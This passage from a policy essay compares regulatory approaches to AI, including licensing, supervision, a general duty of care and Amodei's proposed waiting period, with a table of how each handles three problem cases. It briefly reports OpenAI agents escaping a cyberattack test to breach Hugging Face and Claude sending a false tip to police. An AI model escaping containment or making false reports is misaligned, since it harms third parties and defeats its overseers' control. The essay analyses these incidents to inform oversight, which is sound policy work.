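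Regulators can reduce this burden while keeping the assessment. They could publish a shared set of test questions for children's toys and let small companies rely on tests the model's supplier has already done. Raposo also praises one recent addition to the Act, a ban on AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, because it fixes a specific and demonstrable problem. The criticism therefore supports simpler and narrower product rules, but it does not show that the burden of a lighter version would outweigh its benefits.

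### What the alternatives would catch

Other industries offer several models. Under licensing, a developer would need official permission before training or using certain systems. Under company supervision, inspectors would examine the whole organisation year after year, as they do with airlines and banks. A general duty to prevent harm, which a Commons committee has recommended, would require developers to take reasonable precautions even where no specific rule applied.

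Two proposals from November 2026 deal specifically with AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence.

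The table compares how these approaches would deal with three problems.

| Approach | An agent escapes from a company's test | A criminal misuses a downloaded model | An update makes a toy dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Uncertain in the EU | Only if testing stops publication | Covered |
| Licensing | Covered if tests need a licence | The authority could refuse permission to publish | Covered only if toy companies need licences |
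| Company supervision | Inspectors could find weak containment beforehand | Inspectors could challenge the decision to publish | Reaches the model's supplier, but probably not the toy company |
| General duty | Covered, but mostly after the event | Covered if the developer could reasonably have prevented it | Covered, including faults that no standard mentions |
| Amodei's proposals | Evaluators could object before the test | Outside tests could reveal the danger before publication | Outside their scope |
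| Societal resilience | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Little help to a young child |

**Licensing** would involve officials earliest. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must send the FDA their plans before a trial begins. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to explain, before the cyberattack test, how it would contain its agents. But the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, so an official might well have approved the plan. Licensing can also protect established companies from new competitors, and it would be far too burdensome for most products that use AI.

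Supervision is well suited to catching faults in how a company works. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, with live access to monitoring data. An inspector with similar access at Anthropic might have asked why the company's first search for security incidents had left out some of its records. But supervisors can fail. The US aviation regulator relied on Boeing's own staff for much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An AI supervisor would need experts independent of the companies and the authority to act on what they found.

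UK workplace safety law already contains a general duty of the kind the committee wants. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect staff and the public from the risks of their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. A similar duty for AI could cover cases like Claude's false tip to the police, which seems to fall outside the main reporting laws. But it would be vague, because nobody has yet settled what reasonable containment of an AI agent looks like. Factory inspectors, by contrast, can compare a guard rail with a century of practice.

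Amodei's waiting period is the only proposal here written for AI that helps to build its successors. It would give evaluators time to study a model before its faults could affect the next one. The waiting period would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test, though evaluators inside OpenAI might have objected to the test's setup. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Anthropic would find it easier to comply than a newcomer would. That is a reason to keep the companies from writing the standards or choosing the evaluators, but the proposed checks could still be useful.

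Resilience is the only approach that still works when nobody controls the developer. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and a spam filter stopped the false tip from reaching detectives. Neither defence needed help from the company whose agents had caused the trouble, and both would have worked against a downloaded model. However, potential victims have to pay for these defences, and some of them, such as a four-year-old who cannot judge what a toy says about medicine, cannot defend themselves however well the public is prepared.

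### Combining them

Aviation already combines most of these approaches. Regulators certify each type of aircraft as a product, supervise the companies that build and fly it, and license the pilots. Separate investigators study accidents, and airports prepare for emergencies. One of these safeguards may catch a fault that another misses.

Product safety law could continue to cover AI applications such as toys and medical devices, and legislators could extend it to chatbots that people use in a browser. Supervisors would also oversee a handful of developers of the most advanced models, starting before release and including internal use. A general duty would cover unforeseen harms that fall outside both sets of rules. Spending on resilience would help most with downloaded models and foreign developers, which the other measures can barely reach.

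The parts would need to share information. If a supervisor required model suppliers to announce every significant change, the toy company would know when to repeat its tests. If the product regulator received several complaints about toys that used the same model, it could alert the supervisor. Without this exchange, the combination could cost more than any single approach and still leave gaps.

Legislators would also have to decide which developers to supervise. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A threshold like this is hard to dispute once the figure is known, but it does not measure danger directly and would miss the effects of most fine-tuning. Kwon and Casper suggest judging a system instead by whether the company relies on it for important work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether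 it runs with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's agents would have met at least the last of these tests. These criteria follow the risk more closely, but the regulator would have to rely on the company's description of its systems unless inspectors could check it. A practical rule could use computing power to decide which companies receive inspectors, and let the inspectors decide which systems need attention.
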